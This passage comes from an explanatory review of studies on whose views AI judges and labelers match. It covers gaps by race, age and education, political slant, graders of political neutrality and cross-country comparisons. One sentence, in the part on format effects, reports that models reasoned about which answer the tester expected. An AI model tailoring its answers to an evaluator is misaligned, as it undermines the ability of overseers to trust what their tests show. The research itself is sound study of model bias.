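Age may matter more than race on some tasks, though it gets less attention. Schäfer and colleagues found that both models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.01 points further from an annotator's for each additional year of the annotator's age. That adds up to 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old, about twice the gap for race. Because the yearly figure is rounded, the unrounded total could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. They found no such effect for politeness ratings.

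In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, most instruction-tuned models were closest to the youngest annotators, while base models were generally closest to the oldest. Instruction tuning may have moved the models toward younger people's judgments. But the closest age group also varied by task, so this pattern is weaker than the one for race.

The findings on education depend even more on the task. When Occhipinti and colleagues pooled their three tasks, every model was closest to people with a college degree. This also held for all twelve instruction-tuned models on politeness, but on offensiveness nine of the twelve were closest to people with a high school education or less. The pooled result is therefore misleading for models used to moderate offensive comments.

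Schäfer and colleagues reported a larger education gap. On politeness, the models' ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people without a high school diploma than from those of people with more education. But people without a diploma supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings. Annotators contributed about 22 ratings each to the analysis, so the result probably depends on three or four people.

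### What a gap of 0.047 means

On a five-point scale, the similarity score divides the distance between the judge's rating and the annotator's by four, so a gap of 0.047 is about 0.19 of a step. Across 100 ratings from each group, the judge would be a total of 19 steps further from Black annotators than from white annotators. For example, it could be one step further off on 19 ratings and equally close on the other 81.

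This can be compared with the figures from Schäfer and colleagues. When a judge puts all its probability on one rating, the earth mover's distance is the average number of steps between that rating and the group's ratings. Instruction-tuned models come close to this, since they usually concentrate their probability on one or two ratings. Their figure of 0.19 falls within the range of 0.14 to 0.22 for GPT-4o and Claude. The match is worse for individual tasks. On offensiveness alone, the instruction-tuned models had a gap of 0.023, or 0.09 of a step, which is less than half of what Schäfer and colleagues found.

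The models' overall error was larger than the gap between white and Black annotators. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' politeness ratings averaged 0.38, while people's averaged 0.58. The models' ratings were 0.8 of a step too low, about four times that gap. The choice of model also mattered more than the gap, since instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models across all groups.

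A judge can be closest to white annotators without having learned anything specific to their views, because its general strictness can produce part of the gap. Black annotators' politeness ratings were 0.028 above the overall average, and white annotators' were almost exactly average. A judge that rates nearly every email too low will be further from whichever group gives the highest ratings, which here would account for a gap of about 0.03. On offensiveness, the judges tend to start out at or above people's ratings. This should bring them closer to Black annotators, who also give higher ratings there, and the gap is indeed smaller.

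A difference of 0.19 of a step hardly matters for a single email, but it matters more when a developer uses the same judge for a million texts, because a consistent bias doesn't cancel out the way random errors tend to. For example, a system that removes every comment rated 4 or above would repeatedly make the same kind of mistake on comments near the cutoff.

### Evidence against a general lean

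In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) concluded that researchers who label data with language models need not worry much about underrepresenting particular groups. They tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets: the two POPQUORN tasks, the NLPositionality volunteers' judgments of hate speech, and Wikipedia comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. Using three versions of each prompt, they collected 75,223 AI labels. They counted an AI label as agreeing with an annotator only if the two gave identical labels.

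For every group, Brown and colleagues report a probability of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55. These numbers appear to be converted regression coefficients, for which 0.5 means no difference between groups, rather than the share of annotators the models agreed with. If so, 0.55 means the odds of agreement are about 1.22 times (0.55/0.45) as high for one group as for the other. A model that agreed with 60% of the second group's labels would agree with about 65% of the first group's.

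The models also favored different groups on different datasets. They agreed more with white annotators on both POPQUORN tasks, but more with non-white annotators on the NLPositionality texts. They agreed more with men on the Wikipedia comments, but less with men on the NLPositionality texts. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that the differences come from the datasets rather than the models, since all three models usually favored the same group within a dataset.

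In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree more with some demographic groups than others consistently across datasets. They ran three models on five collections of offensive or hateful texts with about 220,000 human ratings. The models matched women better than men in four datasets and worse in the fifth. They matched Hispanic annotators slightly better than white annotators in one dataset and worse in two others. The only consistent difference was that the models' ratings correlated more strongly with white annotators' ratings than with Black annotators' ratings in all five datasets.

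That consistent difference was small for individual ratings. In an earlier version of the study, which used two models, Alipour and colleagues estimated that the odds of an exact match were 11% lower for Black annotators than for white annotators, after adjusting for other factors. At those odds, a model that matched 60% of white annotators' ratings would match about 57% of comparable ratings by Black annotators.

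The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On POPQUORN, Brown and colleagues found the same lean toward white annotators as Schäfer and colleagues did. They also found that models agreed more with college graduates on politeness and less on offensiveness, as Occhipinti and colleagues did for most instruction-tuned models. The Wikipedia data doesn't record race, so the only evidence that the favored racial group changes comes from NLPositionality.

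### What a white/non-white split hides

Brown and colleagues combined everyone who wasn't white into one group, which can hide a gap that affects only some of them. In the results from Schäfer and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points further from those of Black annotators than from those of white annotators, but only 0.09 points further from those of Asian annotators, and slightly closer to those of Hispanic annotators and a few smaller groups. Combining everyone who wasn't white, weighted by number of ratings, reduces the offensiveness gap to about 0.11 and the politeness gap from 0.14 to about 0.06.

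There are also two reasons to doubt the reversal on NLPositionality. First, Brown and colleagues count 766 non-white annotators and 296 white ones, but in Santy and colleagues' own figures for the hate speech task, white volunteers gave 1,831 ratings and all other named ethnic groups combined gave 1,262. Brown and colleagues' non-white group may therefore include many people who never gave their ethnicity. Second, Brown and colleagues asked the models whether a text was toxic, whereas the volunteers had judged whether it was hate speech.

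Alipour and colleagues analyzed the groups separately on the same dataset. GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated at 0.66 with those of white annotators, 0.65 with Asian, 0.59 with Hispanic and 0.41 with Black annotators. Combining the Asian, Hispanic and Black annotators into one group would hide this pattern.

### Exact matches and near misses

Counting exact matches discards information about how far apart two ratings are. Suppose a judge rates a comment 2, and 100 people from each of two groups rate it as follows:

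| Distance from the judge's rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 40 | 36 |
| One step away | 40 | 34 |
| Two steps away | 20 | 25 |
| Three steps away | 0 | 5 |
| Average distance | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The judge matches 40% of one group and 36% of the other, a difference that Brown and colleagues would consider minor. The average distance differs by 0.19 of a step, the same gap that Occhipinti and colleagues found. Both descriptions are correct, so a study's conclusion can depend on whether it uses the match rate or the average distance.

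Occhipinti and colleagues argue that group differences are visible only when researchers compare whole distributions of ratings. This probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because Schäfer and colleagues found the gap with a single rating from each model. When Occhipinti and colleagues looked only at the most likely rating, the gaps between racial groups mostly grew for instruction-tuned models.

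### Groups with few raters

Because averages of many ratings are less noisy, a judge can correlate better with a large group even if it resembles a small group just as closely. For a group with *n* raters per text, a standard formula gives the correlation one should expect to measure:

$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the correlation the judge would have with the group's average rating if everyone in the group had rated every text, and *ρ* is the correlation between two individual raters from the group.

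In the social acceptability task of Santy and colleagues, each action had about ten ratings from white volunteers and one or two from Black volunteers. Agreement within each group was a little above 0.5. If *ρ* is 0.5 and GPT-4's true correlation with each group is 0.73, the formula gives a measured correlation of 0.70 with ten raters, 0.60 with two and 0.52 with one. The measured correlations were 0.70 for white volunteers and 0.57 for Black volunteers, so the difference in the number of raters could explain the entire gap.

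Alipour and colleagues' correlations have the same weakness, because white annotators are the largest group in all five of their datasets. Their simplest analysis of individual ratings, which adjusts only for the dataset and the annotators' gender and ethnicity, avoids this weakness because it doesn't average within groups. It still shows a small lean toward white annotators, with the odds of an exact match 7% lower for Black annotators.

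A related problem is that the similarity score makes groups with more raters look closer to judges that spread out their probabilities, as base models do. Suppose half of a group would rate a comment 2 and the other half 3, and a judge gives each rating a probability of 0.5. The judge scores a perfect 1 against a large sample of the group, but 0.875 against one person, who has to pick either 2 or 3. A judge that puts all its probability on 2 scores 0.875 on average in both cases.

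Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this by keeping one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and repeating the comparison 20 times. The gaps for base models shrank considerably, and a few changed sign. The gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of these models remained closer to white annotators. They therefore trust the ordering of the groups more than the size of the gaps. The 0.089 gap for base models largely reflects the number of raters, and the 0.047 gap for instruction-tuned models is probably too high as well.

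The POPQUORN results also depend on a small number of Black annotators. They gave about 12% of the ratings that Schäfer and colleagues analyzed, which suggests roughly 33 people for offensiveness and 63 for politeness. Sun, Schäfer, Brown, Alipour, Occhipinti and their colleagues all used POPQUORN. Their agreement shows that many models' labels compare with these people's ratings in a similar way, but it doesn't show that another few dozen Black Americans would give the same result. The other four datasets in Alipour and colleagues' study are more useful for testing that.

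Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, used the DICES safety ratings, which avoid some of these problems because every rater judged every conversation and the racial groups are of similar size. They divided the raters into ten groups by race and gender, then compared GPT-4's correlation with each group to its correlation with thousands of random groups of the same size. None of the ten correlations was unusually high or low by comparison.

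This test is fair but not very sensitive. For Latina women, chance could produce any value from 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could match one group noticeably worse than another without the test detecting it. Movva and colleagues say the dataset is too small to settle the question.

They also found that raters with the same background varied a great deal in how closely they matched GPT-4. The standard deviation of individual raters' correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 across the whole pool, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within the ten groups. A rater's race and gender therefore do little to predict how closely GPT-4 matches that person.

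GPT-4 sometimes disagreed with the raters as a whole. It called 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe, usually because the chatbot had given harmless-sounding advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It called 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased statement, such as a positive stereotype, or had failed to object to a hateful one.

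### Texts that people disagree about

Brown and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of whether a model agreed with an annotator was how much people disagreed about the text. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same label and highest when the labels are evenly spread. Alipour and colleagues found a similar result for a text's difficulty, which they measured by how far its labels were from an even spread, essentially entropy with the scale reversed. Their statistical model scored 0.015 out of a possible 1 on a standard measure of fit when it included only the dataset and the annotators' gender and ethnicity, and 0.213 when they added difficulty and several other factors.

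Much of the effect of disagreement follows from arithmetic. If ten people split nine to one on whether a comment is toxic, a judge that gives the majority's answer agrees with 90% of them. If they split five to five, either answer agrees with 50%. Disagreement among people lowers agreement with any judge, including one that always sides with one group, so a strong effect of disagreement doesn't rule out an effect of race.

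Difficulty can still create a false gap between groups if they rated different texts. Suppose a judge always gives the majority label, and one group rated comments on which 90% of people agree while another rated comments on which only 60% agree. The judge would match the first group 90% of the time and the second 60%, even if both groups would have labeled the same comments identically.

This can't explain everything. Schäfer and colleagues adjusted for each text and still found that the models were further from Black annotators. In Alipour and colleagues' analysis, adjusting for difficulty and the other factors made the difference between white and Black annotators larger. One reason may be that they adjusted for how strict each annotator was. Their models tended to match people who gave higher offensiveness ratings than others, so if Black annotators were stricter on average, the unadjusted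 results would have understated the difference. Brown and colleagues got much the same results for each group without adjusting for disagreement, so that adjustment doesn't explain why their effects were small.

### Labels that may have leaked into training

POPQUORN and most of the other datasets are public, so their labels could be in the models' training data. A model that had memorized a comment's average rating would seem to share the views of the people who rated it. In POPQUORN, about three quarters of the annotators were white. Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge that such leakage would improve the fit they measured. It could also produce a lean toward white annotators that would disappear on new texts.

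Leakage probably doesn't explain the NLPositionality results on GPT-4, because Santy and colleagues collected new ratings from volunteers over the year before they published. But this is also the comparison where the number of raters could explain the whole gap. A better test would have people of known background rate texts written after the model's training data ends, with equal numbers from each group rating every text.

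### From ratings to preference labels

None of these results carries over directly to preference labels, because ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. Suppose a judge rates the helpfulness of two responses 2 and 3, a generous annotator rates them 4 and 5, and a second annotator rates them 3 and 2. Each of the judge's ratings is two points from the generous annotator's and one point from the second annotator's, but the judge agrees with the generous annotator, not the second, about which response is better.

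A judge that rates emails as less polite than Black annotators do could therefore still agree with them about which of two emails is more polite, or it could disagree with them more often than the ratings suggest. If a gap of 0.047 appeared in preference labels, it would equal 4.7 percentage points. For example, the judge might give the apologetic note to the landlord a probability of 0.60 when 60% of white tenants and 55.3% of Black tenants prefer it. Most tenants in both groups would still get the response they prefer. If the judge instead gave the note 0.52, and the shares were 52% and 47.3%, most Black tenants would not.

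Researchers could use PRISM to test whose preferences an AI judge matches when no group is specified, because the dataset records participants' backgrounds and their ratings of up to four responses to the same prompt. They could turn each participant's ratings into preferences, have the judge choose between the same responses, and compare how often it agrees with each group. Since only one person rated the responses to each prompt, the comparison would need many prompts per group and an adjustment for what each group chose to talk about.

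## Opinion surveys and political tests

Datasets of rated texts usually have only a few annotators from each group per text. Opinion polls often have thousands of respondents per question, and pollsters record each person's politics, religion and income. Researchers can therefore ask a model poll questions and compare its answers with those of each group. This is only indirect evidence about AI labelers, because it measures the opinions a model states rather than the labels it gives.

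### Putting poll questions to a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a test built from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics such as guns, privacy and religion, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans.

The researchers take the model's probability for each lettered option, much as Lee and colleagues did with preference labels, and leave out the option to refuse. They then compare these probabilities with the share of each group that chose each option, using the similarity score that Occhipinti and colleagues later used, and average the scores over all the questions.

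Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, another developer. The table compares an OpenAI base model, davinci, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback:

| Similarity to people who are | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Earning under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
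| Earning $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's answers were closer to those of poor people than rich people, but the answers of the feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, were closer to those of rich people. The gap between liberals and very conservative people also grew from almost nothing to 0.060. However, text-davinci-003 scored lower than the base model with every group in the table, and the drop for very conservative people was about twice the drop for liberals. The two models differ in other ways too, so feedback training may not account for the whole change.

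The scores are lower partly because text-davinci-003 usually gives a single option a probability above 0.99, while the similarity score tends to be higher for spread-out answers when a group is divided.

Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models with each group's most common answers. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 gave answers close to those most common among liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which the researchers describe as almost a caricature of those groups. An AI labeler that did the same would record near-unanimous preferences for groups that are divided.

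Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. All the models poorly matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers included almost nobody over 65, and that their youth and education also fit the pattern. They don't conclude that the labelers caused it, because OpenAI hasn't published the data behind its commercial models.

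The lean also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives. On average, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on only about 58% of topics.

Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in 2023 with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The model they tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Yang has since tested reward models with OpinionQA's questions.

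### Whether the answers are stable

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised a serious objection to this method. They put questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models and found that the order and lettering of the options strongly affected the answers. Many models favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results, the models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

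A model that answers at random still appears to resemble some groups more than others. If one group splits 50–50 on a yes/no question and another splits 80–20, a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 scores 1.0 for similarity to the first group and 0.7 for similarity to the second. Over a whole survey, it will look most like the group with the most evenly divided opinions. This could explain why the base models tested in OpinionQA seemed closest to people with low incomes.

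Santurkar and colleagues had shuffled the options and changed the prompt's format, and their results held up. That is a good reply to the complaint about the letter A, but not to the one about random answers, because an even spread stays even in any order. This second complaint has less force against text-davinci-003, which puts 99% of its probability on one option.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues criticized the multiple-choice format, using the Political Compass Test, an online quiz that asks how far people agree with 62 statements. Models often decline to pick an answer, so researchers add instructions that force them to. Röttger and colleagues found that models answered differently without these instructions, and that answers also varied with the instruction used and with small changes to the statements. The answers changed again when models could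 write freely.

Current models' answers still depend on the format and language of the question. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Requiring a yes or no changed the results, sometimes substantially, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer the tester expected. Most models also gave answers more favorable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English.

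The objection that forced choices are unrealistic is weaker for AI labelers than for chatbots. A chatbot's user rarely asks it to pick A, B, C or D, but an AI labeler's whole job is to pick "1" or "2". The instability also matters more for labelers, because a change in the instructions could change the labels that train another model. Averaging over both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, corrects for the order of the options but not for the wording of the instructions.

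### Judgments of what is reasonable

Questions with numerical answers avoid lettered options. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and 500 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things that matter in law, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a home and the days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. About half the people gave the ideal amount instead. The models came from six developers and dated from 2024 and 2025.

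The researchers treated each set of 25 answers as a list of numbers, rescaled so that dollars and days carried similar weight. They measured how alike two lists were with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the numbers in one list are all the same multiple of those in the other. To compare the models with a group, they assembled thousands of artificial respondents by drawing each of the 25 answers at random from the group's answers. The models were slightly more similar to men, white people, people over 44 and graduates:

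| Group | Similarity | Comparison group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.702 | Women | 0.695 |
| White | 0.702 | Non-white | 0.686 |
| Aged 45 or older | 0.706 | Aged 18–44 | 0.691 |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 0.706 | Less education | 0.687 |

These differences are small. A randomly chosen artificial graduate is closer to the models than a randomly chosen artificial non-graduate about 57% of the time. For men and women, the figure is about 53%.

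All four differences are statistically significant, but that doesn't mean much here because almost any difference becomes significant with enough artificial respondents. The test statistics imply about 10,000 artificial respondents per group, while only about 250 real people gave reasonable amounts, and about 65 of them weren't white. The test can't show whether another 250 people would produce the same result.

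Only three differences between the human groups appeared across the 25 questions. Graduates gave higher attorney's fees, and men gave higher interest rates and higher prices for a permit to demonstrate. Patel and colleagues call their demographic findings preliminary.

In the finding on age, "older" mostly means people between 45 and 64, since only 7% of the people who gave reasonable amounts were 65 or older. The finding therefore may not conflict with OpinionQA, where the models matched people over 65 poorly.

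The models' answers differed from people's overall much more than they favored one group over another. The median person would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days, while the median model answer was 90 days. People thought a carmaker should spend 15% of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5%. Patel and colleagues see a possible lean toward governments and corporations. Some of this apparent lean may reflect legal knowledge. US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order, and the models may have repeated that rule while people answered with what they thought was fair.

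Patel and colleagues note that their results conflict with studies that find chatbots liberal. They suggest this may be because their questions are less obviously political or because their respondents were themselves liberal. They can't check the second explanation because they didn't ask respondents about their politics.

### Political leanings in what models write

Most chatbots score at or left of the center on standard political tests. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave several chatbots a Danish news outlet's quiz for matching voters with candidates. All of them scored at the center or to its left, near the Social Democrats and a green party called The Alternative. In *Large Means Left* (2025), larger models leaned further left. On a scale where higher means further left, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged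 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and larger ones 22%.

A model's measured political leaning depends on the kind of test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Swiss study, found that models that leaned left on abstract statements came out near the center on concrete policy decisions. An abstract statement can be easy to agree with because it doesn't mention any downsides.

Other researchers let models write freely and asked people to judge the slant. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and showed them, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared the answers in pairs and made 180,126 evaluations. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic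 views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business adds that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

The agreement between the parties is the most convincing part of this evidence. If only Republicans had seen a lean to the left, that perception could have reflected their own distance from the center. Still, an accurate answer can look slanted to both sides when the facts favor one of them, so perceived slant isn't the same as bias. The participants also judged which answer was more slanted, not which was better, so these comparisons aren't preference labels. But when the researchers instructed a model to be neutral, people saw less slant and reported being more satisfied. This suggests preference labels from the same people might reward neutral answers.

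The Washington Post ran a similar test of six models in June 2026, using political questions that researchers had designed. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had found the same order for the two companies a year before. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers market as conservative, leaned left more often than not. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* notes that President Trump had by then signed an executive order calling for neutral AI models.

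### The Swedish election study

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, reached a different conclusion about OpenAI. They tested six models in Swedish in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from online quizzes for voters, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, letters and opinion pieces. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models.

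A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the stance of each text. The researchers converted the labels to numbers, from +2 for a text that gave only arguments in favor to −2 for one that gave only arguments against. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts with only arguments for, one mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 with only arguments against. Its average was:

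$$\frac{2(11) + 1(1) + 0(25) - 1(17) - 2(20)}{74} = -0.46$$

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also far more supportive of repealing Sweden's law on changing legal gender. A model that supported every proposal would have scored high on both, so Grok's answers look like a real conservative lean on this subject. Grok also supported stricter migration and crime policies more than the others did.

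OpenAI's model was the most balanced of the six. Most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, while most of Grok's were neutral on only nine. The Post's test had put OpenAI at the opposite end. The tests used different OpenAI models, languages and tasks, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a model's score on one test will carry over to another.

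All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model. The ranking is also hard to interpret. The quizzes give each party a score of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, never 0, so a perfectly neutral model would be closest to the party with the mildest positions, whatever that party's politics. The Social Democrats also oppose a third legal gender as firmly as the right-wing parties do, so Grok's conservative texts on that question brought it closer to the Social Democrats.

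Some of the prompts weren't very neutral either. Bruinsma and colleagues cite a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. That may be why no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal in the neutral version. When asked to argue a particular side, all the models usually complied.

The whole study also depends on an AI labeler, Gemini. The researchers prepared 540 texts for two people to label independently, but hadn't finished this check when they published. If Gemini tends to label arguments for one side as balanced, the study would count some slanted texts as neutral.

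### How AI judges score political texts

A model can write balanced texts and still favor one side when it grades other texts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for political bias by scoring matched statements from the left and the right on the same topics. All three publicly available reward models they tried gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained reward models to prefer true statements over false ones, and these also favored the left in 11 of 12 cases. A simple model based only on short word sequences showed no clear pattern, so writing style probably doesn't explain the result. The scores were for single statements, not for responses to a user's request.

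In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had AI judges score political texts directly. They gave eight models 20 role-play scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work, and had three other models or model versions score the responses from −100 (completely right-wing) to +100 (completely left-wing). To test the judges, they also had them score three texts whose slant was known. The left-leaning text averaged +50.1, the right-leaning text −62.3, and the deliberately balanced text +15.5.

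If +15.5 represents balance for these judges, scores should be measured from there rather than from zero. Measured from zero, Grok's average of −7.8 looks almost centrist and Llama's +38.6 looks strongly left-wing. Measured from the balanced text, both are about 23 points away, in opposite directions. One text isn't enough to fix the center of a scale, but it does show how much the choice of center can change the comparison.

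Part of the +15.5 may come from the scale and not from the judges. The judges rated each text on ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The traits appear to come in opposing pairs, such as tradition and progress, or moral certainty (apparently conservative) and nuanced pragmatism (apparently liberal). A balanced text is almost bound to show more nuance than certainty. If all the traits had equal weight, a text with the highest score for nuance, the lowest for certainty and middling scores for everything else would get +20. PoliticsBench weights the traits, so the exact figure would differ, but a judge could follow the instructions perfectly and still place a balanced text on the left.

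News articles give some evidence without this problem. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on political tests with how they labeled articles. The models often labeled neutral articles as left-leaning. They recognized 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones, so a developer who used them to find extreme content would miss most of it, especially on the right.

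The models classified articles labeled neutral as left-wing. We might expect the opposite from left-leaning judges, because a person on the left who takes their own views as the center will see a neutral article as right-wing. The models may have learned from their training data that people often describe the news media as left-leaning, or the articles may have leaned left in ways that the original labels missed, but the results don't show which explanation is right.

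### How OpenAI and Anthropic grade neutrality

Developers also use AI graders to show that their products are politically neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the answers for five faults:

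- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

By this standard, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. The estimate covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics, so it is consistent with the studies in which people saw a clear slant. On the test prompts, charged liberal wording made the models less neutral than charged conservative wording did.

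OpenAI checked the grader against reference answers it had created to illustrate its own rules for objectivity. It doesn't mention any check by people from different parties. Such a check would matter most for one-sided coverage, which counts as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". The grader has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate, and Democrats and Republicans often disagree about that.

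Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that relies less on finding the political center. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay arguing for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The two Claude models scored 94% and 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

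Anthropic's model was again grading Anthropic's own products, so the company repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of the pairs. In a similar test with human graders, agreement was 85%, which Anthropic took as a sign that models are more consistent than people.

However, consistent graders aren't necessarily neutral. Two graders who share a political lean will agree with each other and both be wrong. Some of the disagreement among the human graders may also have been political, and a test of neutrality needs to capture that kind of disagreement. Anthropic doesn't report the human graders' politics, so readers can't tell whether it was.

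The two graders also applied the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer noted that the issue was complex instead of doing what the user had asked. Claude rated such pairs uneven. The graders differed most on Llama 4, the model with the lowest score.

Anthropic concluded that the results didn't depend strongly on the grader, but *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to compare the two encyclopedias' political neutrality, concluded that the choice of judge materially affects the result. Nobody had yet checked that panel's ratings against human ones. The conclusions may differ because comparing two answers for length and effort probably leaves less room for judgment than deciding whether an encyclopedia article is neutral.

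Democrats and Republicans have already rated the answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected, so those answers would make a good test for these graders. A company could have its grader score the same answers and see whether the scores fit one party's ratings better than the other's.

### Do survey answers predict labels?

PoliticsBench has some of the most direct evidence on whether judges score texts according to their own political views. Khetan and Khetan chose three judges because the models' own answers differed politically. In early tests, Grok was the furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini the furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet somewhere between them. Their scores for the balanced text were nearly the same, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points on a 200-point scale, although they should have differed if each judge had scored according to its own views. The judges also agreed closely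 on the rest of the benchmark. In this case a model's stated politics did little to predict its labels, but three judges are too few to settle the question.

The demographic results agree more on age than on education, although they come from different models. In OpinionQA, most of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to highly educated people. But on offensive comments, most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested were closest to the least educated group. On age, OpinionQA found that models matched people over 65 poorly, and Schäfer and colleagues found that models' offensiveness ratings were further from those of older annotators.

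A model's opinions don't always predict its labels, because stating an opinion is a different task from choosing the better of two responses. A model might support rent control in a survey and still prefer a response that drafts an apologetic note to a landlord, because the user asked for help with a late payment and not for a view on housing policy. Its opinion is more likely to affect the label when a user asks whether the city should cap rents and the two responses disagree.

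A model's politics also depend on the prompt. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on short news items. Sometimes they added a description of the user, such as an older religious conservative, and sometimes a paragraph of the user's opinions. Both could shift the model's stance, and the models most swayed by opinions weren't always those most swayed by identity. The prompts that AI labelers see often contain similar hints, since users mention their jobs, families and beliefs. A labeler whose instructions name no group could therefore lean differently from one user to the next.

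Fu and colleagues also had three AI judges score the models' comments on a left-right political scale. When the prompt contained nothing about the user, every pair of judges ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far a comment shifted when the prompt included both a description of the user and the user's opinions, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.76. High agreement among AI judges on one kind of score, like the agreement PoliticsBench reports, may therefore not extend to another.

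A direct test would take a few dozen models with different survey answers and have each choose between the same pairs of responses to political questions, with each pair shown in both orders. Democrats and Republicans would label the same pairs. If the models with more liberal survey answers also sided more often with the Democrats, surveys would be an easy way to screen AI labelers. If they didn't, developers would have to test the labels directly.

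## Judgments compared across countries and cultures

Most annotators in the studies so far lived in the United States. Researchers can test whether AI judges resemble people in one country more than another by having people in each country label the same items, then comparing the AI's labels with each group's. For *Multi3Hate*, an early test of this kind, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people in five countries label memes for hate speech. American and Indian labels matched on 67% of the memes, the lowest agreement between any two countries. The five models they tested were closest to the American labels, even when the memes and prompts were in another country's main language.

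In a 2026 test, newer models' judgments were closer to those of Chinese raters than to those of American raters, but much of this apparent similarity to Chinese raters came from how the models use a rating scale.

### The same pictures, rated in two countries

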